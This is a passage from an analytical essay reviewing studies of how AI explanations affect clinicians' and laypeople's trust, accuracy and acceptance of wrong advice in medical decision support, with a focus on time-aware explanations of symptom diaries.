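Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) found a similar pattern in *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*. They gave 17 clinicians (six doctors, seven nurses or paramedics, and four people in other healthcare jobs) predictions of sepsis risk through two interfaces. One was a static summary of feature importance, with text explaining its clinical meaning. The other let users question the model interactively and in several formats.

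Each clinician judged three patients with each interface, and the researchers balanced the order. The system was right about two of the three patients. For the other, it either raised a false alarm or missed a patient at risk. Fredriksdotter and colleagues describe resisting the wrong prediction as appropriate scepticism.

| Measure | Static summary | Interactive interface |
|---|---|---|
| Usability (0 to 100) | 85.9 | 71.3 |
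| Correct decisions after the advice | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Appropriate scepticism, everyone | 65% | 47% |
| Appropriate scepticism, with intensive care experience | 86% | 86% |
| Appropriate scepticism, less experienced | 50% | 20% |
| Clinicians who showed automation bias | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

Clinicians were about equally accurate with both interfaces. The difference of two percentage points amounts to one decision out of 51, and its 95% interval runs from 16 points in favour of the static summary to 18 points in favour of the interactive interface. With both, clinicians moved towards the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy fell most, by 40 percentage points, when the interactive interface presented a false alarm. Clinicians also became more confident after seeing the advice in the interactive interface (from 3.29 to 3.67), although they were no more accurate.

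The results for scepticism rest on very few people. Each clinician saw one wrong prediction per interface, so the 65% who resisted the error with the static summary and the 47% who did so with the interactive interface are 11 and 8 clinicians. The percentages by experience are consistent with six of seven experienced clinicians resisting the error with each interface, and five of ten less experienced clinicians resisting it with the static summary but only two with the interactive interface. The overall difference is therefore three people. Even if nobody did better with the interactive interface, which would make the evidence for a difference strongest, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.25. Fredriksdotter and colleagues did not test the results by experience for significance.

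The study also can't isolate the effect of temporal detail. Fredriksdotter and colleagues define the interactive interface by how users could question the model, not by any display of change over time. Even if the interface included charts of the patient's history, it also differed from the static summary in how much users had to do, how long it took and how the information was worded. More generally, giving inexperienced clinicians more to explore doesn't necessarily help them find mistakes, and a time-aware display also gives them more to explore. The participants suggested a hybrid, and the researchers recommend a simple default screen with the interactive features available on request.

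### Doctors and laypeople judging skin images

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, by Xu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), examined correct and incorrect AI advice separately for both doctors and laypeople. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence level either alone or with similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or an explanation written by a language model. Laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous. Primary care doctors had the harder task of listing the possible diagnoses for a skin disease.

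Written explanations made laypeople follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), these explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the written explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. If these figures are percentage points compared with unaided judgement, an AI with written explanations would improve laypeople's overall accuracy only if it was right more than about 61% of the time. The AI in the study was good enough for laypeople to do better overall, mostly because it helped them recognise harmless moles.

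Doctors resisted wrong advice better than laypeople. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation, but DHInsights reports that this difference was not statistically significant. The written explanations made doctors' confidence correspond more closely to whether they were right. Laypeople often became more confident in wrong answers.

Xu suggests that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasons against it, while laypeople use the reasons to form an opinion. This is plausible and fits the study's finding that people deferred more when they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis. But doctors and laypeople did different tasks, so expertise may not explain all of the difference between them.

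None of the explanations concerned changes over time, since each case was a picture. The findings still give reason for caution about written accounts such as "breathlessness rose from 1 to 4 in three days", because text drew laypeople furthest towards wrong answers. However, Zewe reports that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The breathlessness example is specific, and patient A could check it against memory. An app that said only that A's breathlessness "has been getting worse" might persuade more people and give them less to check.

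### Explanations that help some clinicians and hinder others

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The participants worked through 65 images three times, at least a day apart. The first time they had no help, the second time they saw the model's estimate, and the third time they also saw an explanation that matched parts of the image to parts of earlier images.

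The model's estimates reduced the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). With the explanations, six participants improved by up to 7.1 days and four got worse by up to 4.6. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, clinical experience and attitude to AI did not predict who would benefit.

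On average, trust did not rise. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a 5-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1, but neither change was significant. One participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates, and that person's error grew by 4.4 days. The model's average error was 9.4 days, far below that of the unaided clinicians, so losing trust in it was usually a mistake.

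With only ten participants, some of this variation is probably noise. The study had no second round without explanations, so it is unknown how much each person's error would have changed anyway. But a larger study of skin cancer, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found a similar spread. Explanations raised the average accuracy of its 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI support alone to 82.7%. Thirty-four did better with the explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

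Nicolson and colleagues also measure reliance without an arbitrary cut-off for calling a numerical estimate wrong. They count reliance as appropriate if a user moves towards a model estimate that is closer to the truth than the user's first estimate, or does not move towards one that is no closer. By this measure, 65.8% of responses were appropriate with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation as well, again not a significant difference.

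The same rule could work for symptom diaries. Suppose a nurse puts patient A's risk of a flare-up at 30% and the model puts it at 55%. If A then has a flare-up, the model was closer and the nurse should have moved towards its estimate, but if A stays well, she should not have. A single patient proves little, but the rule becomes informative over many.

### Lower trust but more agreement

People can also follow a system's advice more while saying they trust it less. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose strep throat from a photograph and a short description. For the first four patients, participants saw the Centor score, a familiar checklist based on symptoms and age. For the next four, they saw a mock-up AI's diagnosis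 along with accuracy figures, a chart of how much features such as redness and pus contributed to it, or photographs of other cases.

| Measure | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature chart | AI with example cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Patients without strep referred for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

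Clinicians trusted a new AI with a feature chart less than the Centor score, an old checklist that they know well and that professional bodies endorse. Trust did not differ significantly among the three AI groups. No group saw the AI's diagnosis without supporting information, so the experiment doesn't show whether clinicians would have trusted the AI more without the chart.

The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Participants recognised 60% to 62% of strep cases with the AI and 10% with the Centor score. But the AI labelled each patient positive or negative, while the Centor score gave patients with strep a likelihood of only 11% to 17%. A clinician who saw such a low number could reasonably have answered "negative".

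The AI was right about every patient, so the experiment can't show how often participants would have followed wrong advice. They hedged by referring more healthy patients for a test when the AI came with a feature chart or accuracy figures. Similar caution would limit the harm from a wrong flare-up prediction if a confirmatory check were quick and cheap, but it would also take some of the time the model was supposed to save.

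### What reviews say about explanations and trust

Three reviews have counted how often explanations raised clinicians' trust. They cover all kinds of explanations and mostly concern images, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect from explaining how symptoms change over time.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers studies found in a search up to March 2023. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers studies found in a search up to May 2025 and includes only those with at least 30 participants. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) covers medical images.

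| Review | Results on trust | Increase | Decrease | No effect | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* | 33 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The review of medical images is much more favourable than the one by Jackson and colleagues. This may be partly because it also counted confidence and ratings of how plausible the explanations were, which aren't the same as trust in the model. Excluding small studies could also have made a difference. Jackson and colleagues state in their summary that explanations increased clinicians' trust, but they found this in only four of ten studies.

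Counting studies is crude because it gives small and large studies the same weight and ignores the size of the effect. One of the studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues counted as showing no effect had two participants. They judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies they counted.

One of the five favourable studies used data collected over time. Its model predicted infection with drug-resistant bacteria from intensive care patients' records, and clinicians said the explanations increased their trust. However, the study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. It also compared explanations with no explanations, so even with better reporting it would be little evidence about the effect of temporal detail.

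Explanations improved decisions less often than the favourable counts for trust might suggest. Of the 13 studies in which Jackson and colleagues could compare performance with and without explanations, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Only five of the 45 studies in their review measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Readers can therefore rarely check whether the people whose trust rose were the ones who made better decisions.

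### When a history exposes a mistake and when it hides one

Whether a time-aware explanation helps users catch a mistake probably depends on why the model is wrong. If the explanation shows patient A's breathlessness rising from 1 to 4 over three days, somebody who remembers how A felt three days ago can notice that the 1 was mistyped. But the alarm can also be false when the entries are correct, for example if A filled in today's diary just after climbing the stairs and no flare-up follows. The explanation is then accurate, because breathlessness did rise and the model did use the rise, so checking it would only make the nurse surer of a wrong prediction.

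A true explanation can also make a false all-clear reassuring. The model puts B's risk at 17%, just below a 20% threshold for concern, and explains that B's breathlessness hasn't changed in three days. That explanation is true and reassuring even if B is about to have a flare-up that the model has missed.

*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this distinction with chest X-rays. 85 doctors and medical students each saw 80 images with an AI's suggestion, which was right for 70% of the images. The suggestions came with no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation or both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the suggestion was right.

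When the AI was wrong, mostly correct explanations tended to mislead people, while explanations full of factual errors tended to help them notice the mistake. The risk of being misled was greatest with text: people were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion if it came with a mostly correct written explanation than if it came with none. Combining text with a heat map worked better, and people's accuracy was 6.3% higher with the combination than with no explanation when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion.

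Participants ranked the written explanations best on average and heat maps worst. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. But when the AI's suggestions were wrong, participants made more mistakes with text alone than with heat maps alone.

By analogy, A's mistyped entry is a factual error that could reveal that the model is wrong, while the climb up the stairs shows how correct facts can support a wrong prediction. The analogy is limited because a doctor can compare an explanation of an X-ray with the X-ray itself. A nurse usually can't check how A felt three days ago, so she may miss errors that would be obvious in an image.

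Whether time-aware explanations lead users to follow more or less wrong advice therefore depends on how many of the model's errors come from faulty records. Suppose again that users with static explanations follow 40% of wrong advice. With time-aware explanations, they follow 10% of it when the record is faulty, because they spot the mistake, but 50% when the record is correct, because the history is persuasive.

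| Share of errors due to faulty records | Wrong advice followed, static | Wrong advice followed, time-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 46% |
| 25% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |

These rates are invented, but they show why one experiment could find that temporal detail protects users while another found that it misleads them. Time-aware explanations would look safer than they are in a study whose wrong cases all came from typing errors, and their main advantage would not appear in a study that used only correct records.

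Several findings suggest that users will catch mistakes, though all of them come from people who could judge the reasons for the advice themselves. The doctors in the skin study resisted wrong advice, as did the clinicians with intensive care experience in the sepsis study. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, as they should.

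The evidence that explanations make mistakes more convincing is at least as strong. It includes the results for laypeople in the skin study, for written explanations of chest X-rays and, more tentatively, for less experienced clinicians in the sepsis study. Jackson and colleagues also found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues review an experiment on chemotherapy prescriptions in which explanations made 41 practitioners more willing to accept recommendations but didn't help them identify the incorrect ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, links over-reliance to highly reassuring explanations and to time pressure.

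None of these experiments varied temporal detail alone, so they can't show which effect would be larger. They suggest that the answer would differ between users. A nurse who examined patient A this morning might ask about the stairs, while a colleague who sees only the screen has no reason to.

The order in which users see information may also matter. Since people in the skin study deferred more when the explanation came first, a system could show the diary, ask for the nurse's own estimate and only then reveal the model's estimate and reasons. It could also reveal the reasons one at a time. Yao (2026) tested this in a master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, using an AI that judged whether short news items were true. Only the presentation of the AI's advice and attributions varied. People ended up agreeing with about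 61% of wrong advice both when they saw the advice alone and when all the attributions appeared at once. Fewer switched to the wrong answer when the attributions appeared step by step, but the statistical evidence for a difference was weak.

Another version in Yao's experiment added a cue about the explanation's limits. People then agreed with less of the wrong advice, but possibly also with less of the right advice. A warning beside A's chart, such as "This estimate does not take recent exercise into account", could have the same drawback. A nurse who read it would remember to ask about the stairs, but she might also dismiss a real deterioration in a patient who had been for a walk.
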